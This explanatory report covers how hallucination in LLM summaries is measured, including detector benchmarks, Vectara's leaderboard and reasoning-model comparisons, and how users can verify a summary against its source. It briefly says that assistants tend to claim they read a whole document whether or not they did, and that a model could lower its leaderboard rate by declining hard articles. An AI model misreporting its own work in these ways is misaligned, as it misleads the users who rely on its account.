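Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested more detectors on FaithBench and three other human-labeled datasets. (RAG systems find documents and give them to a model.) They left out the benign and questionable cases, which made the FaithBench test somewhat clearer. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries.

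| Detector | FaithBench | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini as judge | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| o3-mini with labelled examples (FaithJudge) | 84.0% | Not tested |

HHEM and GPT-4o are at a disadvantage on FaithBench because Bao and colleagues used them to choose the hard cases. Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 76.6% to 73.2% on a set of older summaries.

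The last row shows FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' own method. Before judging a summary, the model reads nine other summaries of the same article, with notes from human annotators marking the errors in each. It flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. This large improvement makes sense because several models are likely to make errors on the same confusing passage. But because people have to label those nine summaries first, FaithJudge can compare models on a fixed set of articles but can't check a summary of a contract a user uploaded this morning.

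Newer models seem to check summaries well without labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues had six graduate students label claims and match key facts in 120 conversation summaries, then tested seven models on the same tasks. Balanced accuracy on the claims ranged from 74.9% to 87.1%, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring highest and GPT-4o scoring 77.4%.

DeepSeek-V3.2's higher score doesn't make it a better detector than FaithJudge, because its 87.1% comes from individual claims in ordinary summaries and FaithJudge's 84.0% from whole summaries chosen for their difficulty. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score always depends on the test used. In one of their examples, a detector marks the same words as an error every time, but its score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, names or sentences.

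### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has published a ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. It sells a commercial version of HHEM, the detector that produces the ranking, and its announcement of the current version ends by offering the detector to customers. Vectara therefore benefits when readers worry about hallucinations and trust HHEM to find them. Its researchers have also published some of the best evidence of HHEM's weaknesses, including FaithBench.

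According to Vectara, each model receives an article and a prompt for a concise, factual summary that uses no inference or outside knowledge, keeps the article's tone and is no longer than 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise it. HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

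The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below that cut-off of 0.5. A summary with one unsupported adjective therefore counts as much as an entirely invented one if both score below it. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could lower it by declining difficult articles. For this reason, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models included only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

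Vectara's prompt bans even obvious inferences, which makes its standard stricter than some others. Maynez and colleagues, for example, didn't count a statement as a hallucination if a reader could infer it from the document.

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,006 documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. By August 2025 the best models had almost no room left to improve. Finix-S1-32B ranked first with a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult, such as an extract from an electronic device's technical manual.

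Rates on the new articles were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, a newly released and far more capable model, had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

The rise from 0.6% to 3.3% doesn't mean that summaries got worse, because the two figures come from different models, which summarised different articles under slightly different instructions. Vectara found higher rates for long articles and for complex ones, and the new collection has many more of both.

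### Why reasoning models score worse

Most of the models above 10% were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara had noticed the pattern earlier in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.3% on the old articles and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning predecessor, scored 3.9%. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares HHEM's verdicts on four models with those of judges set up as in Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test. The table gives the range across three pairs of judges.

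| Model | Reasoning? | Rate by HHEM | Rate by pairs of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3.9% | 2.0–3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 14.3% | 3.1–4.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 1.5% | 1.4–1.9% |
| o1 | Yes | 2.4% | 0.9–1.4% |

Both kinds of detector rate R1 worse than V3, but the gap is about ten percentage points with HHEM and one with the judges. The two kinds of detector rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. HHEM's fourfold difference between R1 and V3 also comes partly from its cut-off of 0.5. The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so typical summaries were about equally good, but R1's scores varied more and many more of them fell below the cut-off.

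#### Additions that a reader would accept

Much of the disagreement comes from R1 adding true details that aren't in the source. One source gave only the name of a show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts, but R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. In another summary, R1 added the word "animated" to describe the film *Rio*. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a check by five annotators of 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. The annotators found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign, which left 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries with more serious problems.

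HHEM's verdicts determined which pairs the annotators saw, so these counts don't estimate how often either model makes a serious error. They show that a large difference in the published rate can come mostly from harmless additions. R1's additions still violated Vectara's instruction to use only the passage.

HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, while a plain model judge agreed on only 14%, so Vectara also concluded that HHEM is better at finding benign additions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because 46 of the 50 summaries contained a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every summary would have agreed 92% of the time. Telling the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence raised its agreement to 78%, so its low agreement was partly due to its instructions.

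#### Longer summaries

Any error rate that counts whole summaries penalises longer ones, so reasoning models could score worse just because they include more facts. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by counting individual claims, and still found no advantage for reasoning. The sources supported 95.7% of claims from R1, a reasoning model, and 96.2% of those from V3, which is not one. The large Qwen3 model scored 93.9% with reasoning and 95.3% without, while GLM-4.6 scored the same either way. The reasoning models did include many more of the key facts, with R1 covering 71.7% and V3 60.1%.

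The drop in faithfulness therefore seems real in some model families, but it is small. The half-point gap between R1 and V3 is statistically significant, but it could still come from the judge, which had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% and may be slightly biased against one model's style.

#### Reasoning itself, or the training behind it

Vectara gave R1's reasoning to V3 to test whether intermediate reasoning caused the errors. If it did, V3's error rate should have risen, but it fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Just telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. Vectara suspects that R1's training made it too helpful, but hasn't tested that.

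Other tests favour reasoning models. Yuan and Zhang compared GPT-4.1, prompted in several ways, with o1, o3 and GPT-5 on eight collections of documents. Two classifiers scored GPT-5 as the most faithful, and human raters also placed it above the four other systems they compared. GPT-5 copied more of the source's wording than most of the others, which may have raised its classifier scores, but the human ratings suggest that its advantage was real. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a later version of R1, both reasoning models, and 15.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 with reasoning also ranked first of 37 models in the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language test that combined faithfulness with factual accuracy.

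More reasoning isn't always better, however. When Yuan and Zhang had GPT-5 reason more, its faithfulness scores fell and its summaries didn't otherwise improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results. On scientific papers, one classifier's score for its summaries rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a moderate amount, then fell to 0.75 with a large amount.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that covers hallucination in general, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, though researchers still dispute this for models with complete post-training. The label "reasoning model" is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates in summaries. R1's 14.3% mostly reflects that one model's habit of adding background, which HHEM flags but most judges accept.

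### How detector errors distort a ranking

If a detector made the same mistakes with every model, its rates would be wrong but its ranking could still be right. Let $r$ be the true share of a model's summaries that are unfaithful, $s$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake. The published rate is then

$$m=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unfaithful summaries from each of two models. The first model is unfaithful in 4% of its summaries, but it often adds harmless background, so the detector wrongly flags 10% of its faithful ones. The second is unfaithful in 6% but stays close to the source, so the detector wrongly flags only 2% of its faithful ones. Their published error rates would be 12.8% and 6.7%, making the first model look almost twice as bad even though it is more faithful.

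Tamber and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion in Vectara's ranking. They ranked the ten FaithBench models by human labels, then counted how many of the 45 pairs of models each of two other rankings put in the opposite order. Vectara's leaderboard reversed 16 pairs, and FaithJudge reversed 6. A random order would reverse about 22 on average, so the leaderboard was better than chance but far from reliable for models close together.

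The comparison favours FaithJudge because it judged the same hard summaries that people had labelled, while the leaderboard covered many easier articles. In their 2024 comparison, Bao and colleagues found that the leaderboard's order broadly matched the human one. The human ranking also changes with the definition of an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too.

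If one model has an error rate of 3% on Vectara's leaderboard and another has 14%, the first probably does follow the instruction to use only the source more closely. A difference of a point or two could easily come from errors in the detector.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding also tests whether models stick to a supplied document, but its requests include questions as well as summaries. Three models judge each response (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the original version), and the test combines their verdicts. The judges also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, so a safe but useless answer earns no credit. This catches some glaring omissions, though the test doesn't check responses against a list of key facts.

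DeepMind used judge models from three companies because a model might favour its own answers. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of this bias in a small check. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while two judges from other companies ranked it first. Combining several judges did no better on FaithBench than using o3-mini alone.

Lenz, a claim-checking site, quotes early results from a guide by the company Galileo, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led with 83.6%. Galileo writes that roughly one in five to one in four factual claims fails even for leading models. That misreads the score, which counts whole responses rather than individual claims. The leading model failed on about one response in six, and most of the claims in a failed response could still have been supported.

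On Vectara's old articles, the same model's hallucination rate was 1.3%, so its failure rate on FACTS Grounding was more than twelve times as high. The judges can't account for most of that gap, because when Vectara used FACTS-style judges on its own summaries, none of the four models had a rate above 4.4%. The documents, the requests and the rule about inadequate answers probably matter more.

### One summary of one document

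A published rate of 3.3% means that a detector flagged about 33 of every 1,000 summaries a model wrote from a particular collection of articles, using a particular prompt. For someone with a single summary, this is at best a starting estimate of the risk. The estimate should be reasonable for a news article of ordinary length if the user gives similar instructions. The risk is probably higher for a long technical manual. A plain request to "summarise this" also differs from Vectara's prompt, which forbids outside knowledge.

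Running a detector on the summary itself gives the user more information, but how much depends on how often similar summaries are unfaithful. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 are, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the faithful ones. It will flag 40 unfaithful summaries and 95 faithful ones, so a flagged summary has about a 30% chance of being unfaithful, and one that passes has about a 1% chance. If the detector finds only 27% of the errors, as Vectara's did in the March 2026 comparison, the risk after a pass would be nearly 4% even with no false alarms, barely below the 5% risk before the check. Either detector could pass a summary of the trial note that left out the postponed funding.

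## How a user can check a summary before relying on it

A user who reads a summary carefully can find contradictions, bad arithmetic and claims that conflict with what they already know, but can't spot an invented duration such as "eight weeks", because it reads exactly like a real one.

### What careful reading misses

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Kirsten Jack, who wrote the paper, had run poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They didn't study memory, and the figure of 27% appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also got the year of publication wrong.

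Illingworth noticed the mistake only because the paper was familiar. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and an exact percentage makes a sentence look checked. It is unclear from the account whether Claude had the paper's full text or only its title, which matters because a missing document needs a different remedy from a misread one. Illingworth adds that newer models make fewer such mistakes. Invented references have almost stopped, and the usual fault now is a summary that overstates its source.

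Someone who has read the document might expect to remember it well enough to spot an error in the summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested a similar expectation with a video. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the video and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The critical question was which sign the car had approached.

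The analysis covered 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary included the wrong sign. People who had forgotten the sign and ignored the summary would have scored about 50% by guessing, so the misleading summary pushed some readers towards the wrong answer. Yet 96.6% remembered whether the scene took place by day or night, so they hadn't forgotten the video as a whole. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that neither being told that an AI had written the summary nor having a low opinion of AI protected participants.

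The researchers deliberately put the wrong sign into the summaries, so these figures don't estimate how often real summaries mislead people. The test also can't distinguish people whose memory changed from people who had forgotten the sign and relied on the summary. Both problems make memory equally unreliable for checking a summary, because the reader is comparing the summary with information that came from it.

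The same researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the two clips, then compared each summary with a list of 19 details. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that every summary contained at least one error. Nineteen of the 20 left out the collision, although the prompt asked for at least 300 words. Video is probably harder for these models than text, and two short clips are a small sample. Still, a reader who hadn't seen the clips would have had no reason to suspect that a collision was missing.

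An earlier experiment found a weaker effect on memory. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and not significantly, while the misleading chatbot had a larger effect, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes. That experiment used text, so it is closer to summarising a document than the video study is. The effect on someone who has read a report may well be smaller than the video study's 39-point gap.

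Going back to the source seems to help. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident. Actively looking for errors in the report, or watching the police body-camera footage, largely removed the harm. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously describes the protection as partial.

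A general warning seems to do much less. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a disclaimer like those on real AI products, alongside a biased AI-generated article, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. The disclaimer had no impact, according to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*. So a user who knows that "AI can make mistakes" still needs to open the document and look for particular mistakes in a sensible order.

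### Confirm that the whole document arrived

Checking individual claims is a waste of time if the model never received the document. The upload may have failed, the scan may have been unreadable, or the file may have been cut off. An essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026) as *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* adds the case of a link to a page behind a login.

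A user can check whether the assistant received the whole document by asking for text that only the document could supply, such as its last sentence and the first sentence of a page near the middle, and comparing both with the original. The last sentence of the trial note is about the postponed funding. If the software had kept only the first two sentences, the assistant would probably give the one about the 12% fall in pain instead. Asking "Did you read the whole document?" is a poor test, because the assistant is likely to say "yes" whether or not it did.

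This check takes a minute and catches a summary invented from a file name or based on half a file. It doesn't prove that the assistant received every page, since a few scanned pages could be missing from an otherwise readable PDF. To test a suspicious page, the user can search the PDF for a word visible on it. If the search finds nothing, the page is probably an image, which some assistants can't read.

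If part of the document is missing, the user should paste in the text or upload the file again, preferably in a new conversation. In the old one, the invented summary is still part of the prompt, and the model may base its next attempt on it.

### Ask for a quotation for every claim

The next step is to have the assistant connect its summary to the document. A request might read:

> List every claim in your summary. For each one, copy the exact sentence from the document that supports it and give its page or section. If no sentence supports it, write "not stated".

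It is hard to judge whether a whole paragraph of a summary is faithful, but a user can easily check whether a quoted sentence appears on page 14, without having to trust the model. The page number saves time and helps the user notice when a real quotation is about something else, such as a different trial in a long report that covers thirty.

If the model is asked for a quotation without the option to write "not stated", it is likely to supply one even if no suitable sentence exists. Illingworth uses a similar prompt, which also asks the model to flag any correlation it described as a cause and any claim from a paper's limitations section.

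Tests by Sun, Bai and Dredze give some reason to expect the quotations to be mostly accurate when the document is in the prompt. Models in those tests copied sentences from a passage almost equally well whether or not the passage contradicted what they had learned in training. The list of claims can be incomplete, however. A quick check is to make sure that every number and name in the summary also appears in the list.

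### Search for the words, then read around them

Illingworth warns that a model can invent the sentence it claims to quote. A user can check each quotation by searching the document for four or five distinctive words from it. A line break, a hyphen or a different style of quotation mark can make the search miss a real quotation, so a shorter phrase is worth trying before concluding that the sentence doesn't exist. If the shorter phrase can't be found either, the claim has no known support and shouldn't be used.

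A user who finds the quoted words in the document still has to check that they support the summary's claim. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether certain medical hypotheses were true and which papers supported their answers. By its counts, the models cited 369 papers, of which 103 were real and only 67 both were real and supported the hypothesis. The models had to come up with the papers themselves, so invented quotations should be much rarer when a model is given the document. But about a third of the real papers didn't support the claim they were cited for, and searching for their titles wouldn't have revealed that.

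So the user needs to read each quoted sentence with the sentences just before and after it, and ask whether someone who had read only those lines would make the summary's claim. For example, the 12% fall in the trial note means little without the sentence that follows it.

Checking a summary works best with the document open, even for someone who read the document yesterday. In the video experiment, people had seen the sign themselves, but many still chose the wrong one after reading the summary.

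### Start with numbers, negations and scope

A user who can't check everything should begin with the details where a small change does the most damage. Numbers, names and dates come first because they take seconds to compare with the source and people tend to repeat them. Negations come next, because dropping "not" from "not statistically significant" reverses the result.

Hedges and limits on scope take more attention to check, because a summary can change them even when every word looks familiar. One abstract in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee reported that, among women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary kept the topic and the patients but turned the association into a cause, stating that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk".

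*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing financial texts that a summariser is likely to get wrong. In its example, the use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. A summariser might report only that their use rose 12%. A user who checked only the number would miss the error. To catch it, the user needs to compare the summary with the source on who the claim is about, where and when it applies, and how certain it is.

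A summary that drops hedges can also worsen an overstatement in the source. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 194,631 articles based on cross-sectional data, meaning data from a single point in time, which can rarely establish a cause. On average, 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts. When five language models summarised some of them, they could make the problem worse by removing hedges and adding causal claims where the article had described only an association. A user can find what the model added by checking the summary against the source, but to find an overstatement that was already in the abstract, they have to look at how the researchers collected their data.

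A hedged claim can also be unsupported. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, a study of how models explain data from personal sensors, gives the example of "may suggest stress", which is unsupported if the data contain no evidence of stress. Likewise, "the drug may be well tolerated" sounds careful, but the trial note doesn't mention side effects.

### Read the source for what is missing

All the checks so far start from the summary, so they can't reveal an omission. To find one, the user has to start from the source.

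The quickest method is to go through the document's headings and check what the summary includes from each section. Many sections will be missing, often for good reason, so the user is looking for a missing section that would change their decision. The conclusion is worth reading in full because it usually contains the author's own view of the main points. So are the limitations section of a research paper and a contract's exceptions, definitions and terms for ending the agreement.

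A user can also ask the assistant to list every condition, exception and deadline in the document, with quotations, and compare the list with the summary. In the legal study by Dou, Mamut and Xu, models found far more of the important details when they listed them piece by piece than when they wrote a summary. But only the user can decide which caveats matter for the decision at hand, as *The summary that ate the caveat* points out.

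Headings are only a rough guide, because an important exception may appear under an unrelated heading. When missing one clause could have serious consequences, only reading the whole document is a sufficient check.

### Whether a better prompt could replace the check

Asking for a faithful summary would be much easier than checking one afterward. Researchers have tested several ways of asking, with mixed results.

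In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. They also tried telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step, which had done well in earlier research on other tasks. This made no significant difference overall, but the effect varied greatly between models, so a phrase that helps with one can hurt with another. With LLaMA 3.3, the number of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion fell from 89 to 76, while with DeepSeek it rose from 46 to 68.

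More specific instructions have done better. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), telling models to stay within the supplied evidence reduced but didn't eliminate unsupported explanations, with the largest reductions in the conditions where they had been most common. Giving the models more data sometimes helped, but sometimes gave them more material for explanations that the data still didn't support. Illingworth cites another 2026 study, of six models and 100 research articles, in which adding guardrails to the prompt could reduce unjustified causal claims.

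A user should ask for the specific things that matter, such as keeping every negation and stating who was studied, and shouldn't expect much from a general request for accuracy. Even the best of these prompts only lowers the error rate by some unknown amount. Asking for quotations may not improve the summary, but it gives the user passages to look up in the source.

Asking the assistant to check its own work is an even weaker check if the user doesn't look at the evidence, because the assistant may repeat its mistake.

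### The trial note, claim by claim

Suppose an assistant has summarised the trial note as follows:

> In a trial of 212 adults, a new drug reduced pain by 12% over eight weeks and was well tolerated. A second phase will begin in March.

The user first asks for the note's last sentence. The assistant replies with the sentence about postponed funding, so the end of the note reached the model. The user then asks for the claims and quotations, and looks up each one.

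| Claim | Quotation the assistant supplies | Is it in the note? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial had 212 adults | "enrolled 212 adults" | Yes | Supported |
| The drug reduced pain by 12% | "Pain fell 12% among those who took the drug" | Yes | Unsupported, because the note doesn't credit the drug with the fall |
| The trial lasted eight weeks | "over an eight-week treatment period" | No | Fabricated, along with its quotation |
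| The drug was well tolerated | Not stated | No quotation to find | Fabricated |
| A second phase will begin in March | "postponed funding for a second phase until March" | Yes | Unsupported, because March is the date for the funding |

Three of the four quotations are in the note, but only one of those three supports its claim. A user who stopped after searching for the quotations would have removed the statement about eight weeks and kept two misleading ones.

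The user then checks each sentence of the note against the summary. The first sentence matches the summary's first claim, the second matches the claim about pain, and the fourth matches the claim about March. The summary's most important omission is the third sentence, which reports that the difference from placebo was not statistically significant.

With these corrections, the summary becomes "In a trial of 212 adults, pain fell 12% among those who took a new drug, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. The sponsor has postponed funding for a second phase until March." It has 36 words and the note has 37, so summarizing and checking a document this short takes far longer than reading it.

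### How many claims to check

For longer documents, it helps to know what a partial check is worth. Suppose that a summary contains 20 claims and that each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}=0.33$$

If errors were independent, a model that is right about 98% of claims would make at least one mistake in about a third of its 20-claim summaries. But errors tend to cluster, for instance when a model confuses two trials and takes several details from the wrong one. At the same average error rate, clustering means fewer summaries contain an error, but those that do contain more of them.

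If the user checks the five claims that matter most and corrects any mistakes, the chance that an error remains somewhere in the summary falls only from 33% to 26%, but the chance of an error among those five falls from almost 10% to nearly zero. Checking a few claims is therefore most useful to someone who will use only those claims.

Random checks are suited to a different purpose, which is estimating the error rate across a large collection of summaries. Suppose a company picks 30 claims at random from thousands of summaries and finds no errors. The true rate could still be fairly high, because a run of 30 correct claims can happen by luck. The highest rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which

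$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05$$

The solution is $p=0.095$, so the company can't rule out that nearly one claim in ten is wrong. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of claims checked. To bring it down to 1%, the company would have to check about 300 claims without finding an error.

The claims have to be chosen at random for this to work. The first 30 claims in a batch, or the 30 that are easiest to look up, may be more reliable than the rest. The result also applies only to that model, with similar documents and the same prompt.

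Within a single summary, it makes more sense to check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong than to pick claims at random. Random sampling is a poor strategy because a user who checks ten out of 20 claims has a 50% chance of missing a single wrong one.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

A simple rule is to check a claim when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the check. If the claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an error would cost $H$ and a check costs $c$, then checking is worthwhile when

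$$pH>c$$

Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the check would reveal the error, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 100 minutes of work or do equivalent harm. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the rule explains why the same summary can need no checking for one purpose and a complete check for another.

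When someone uses summaries to decide which of forty reports to read, most errors do little harm, because reading the chosen reports will reveal them. The user only needs to confirm that the assistant received each document. The serious mistake is an omission that causes the user to skip a report they needed, so any spare time is best used to check the headings of the rejected reports.

Checking matters more when a user passes a summary to a colleague, who will probably assume that the user has compared it with the document. The user should check every number, name, date, negation and limit on scope in the part they pass on, and include the page references so that the colleague can look further. If some claims remain unchecked, a sentence identifying them is more useful than a general disclaimer about AI, because it tells the colleague what to look up.

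Before acting on a summary, a user should apply the full procedure to every claim the action depends on and check for omissions. Illingworth allows about ten minutes to read around a figure, which seems reasonable for a claim that will determine a payment or a treatment. A user who is signing a contract or changing a patient's medication should use the summary only to find the relevant passages in the source, and base the decision on those passages.

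Even a complete check of the claims can miss a change of tone. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people who read AI summaries of positive product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. These were stated intentions, not purchases, but a summary could produce such a shift without any false claims by keeping the praise and dropping the minor complaints. Before buying something, a user can check for this by reading a few of the original reviews, including some critical ones.

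### When reading the source is cheaper

Checking has a cost of its own, and for a short document it is greater than the cost of reading. Let $W$ be the document's length in words, $v$ the user's reading speed, $n$ the number of claims to check, $c$ the time for each one and $s$ the time spent looking for omissions. Reading the source is quicker when

$$\frac{W}{v}<nc+s$$

Suppose the summary has 20 claims, each takes half a minute to look up in a document that is already open, and the search for omissions takes five minutes. The full check takes 15 minutes, long enough to read 3,600 words, or about seven pages, at 240 words a minute. If the document is shorter than that, reading it is quicker than checking the summary. A 30,000-word report would take just over two hours to read, so checking its summary is much quicker, though going through the report's headings for omissions would take more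 than five minutes.

Each claim may instead take Illingworth's two minutes to check, perhaps because each rests on a different source, as is common when an assistant has combined several articles into one answer. The same check then takes 45 minutes, long enough to read almost 11,000 words, so reading the two or three most relevant articles may be a better use of the time than tracing every claim.

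A user who needs only a few claims from a summary can check just those against the source. Looking up one deadline in a seven-page contract takes a minute, and the user needs to read the rest only if another clause might change the deadline.

Even if every claim in a summary is correct, a user may learn less from it than from reading the source. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports on seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about a topic from either chatbot summaries or an ordinary web search. The summaries were faster, but the people who used them had shallower knowledge and included fewer concrete facts in advice they later gave. The experiments compared summaries with web searches, not with reading a single supplied document, so the results may not carry over exactly. But someone who has to answer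 questions about a report in a meeting would probably do better to read it.
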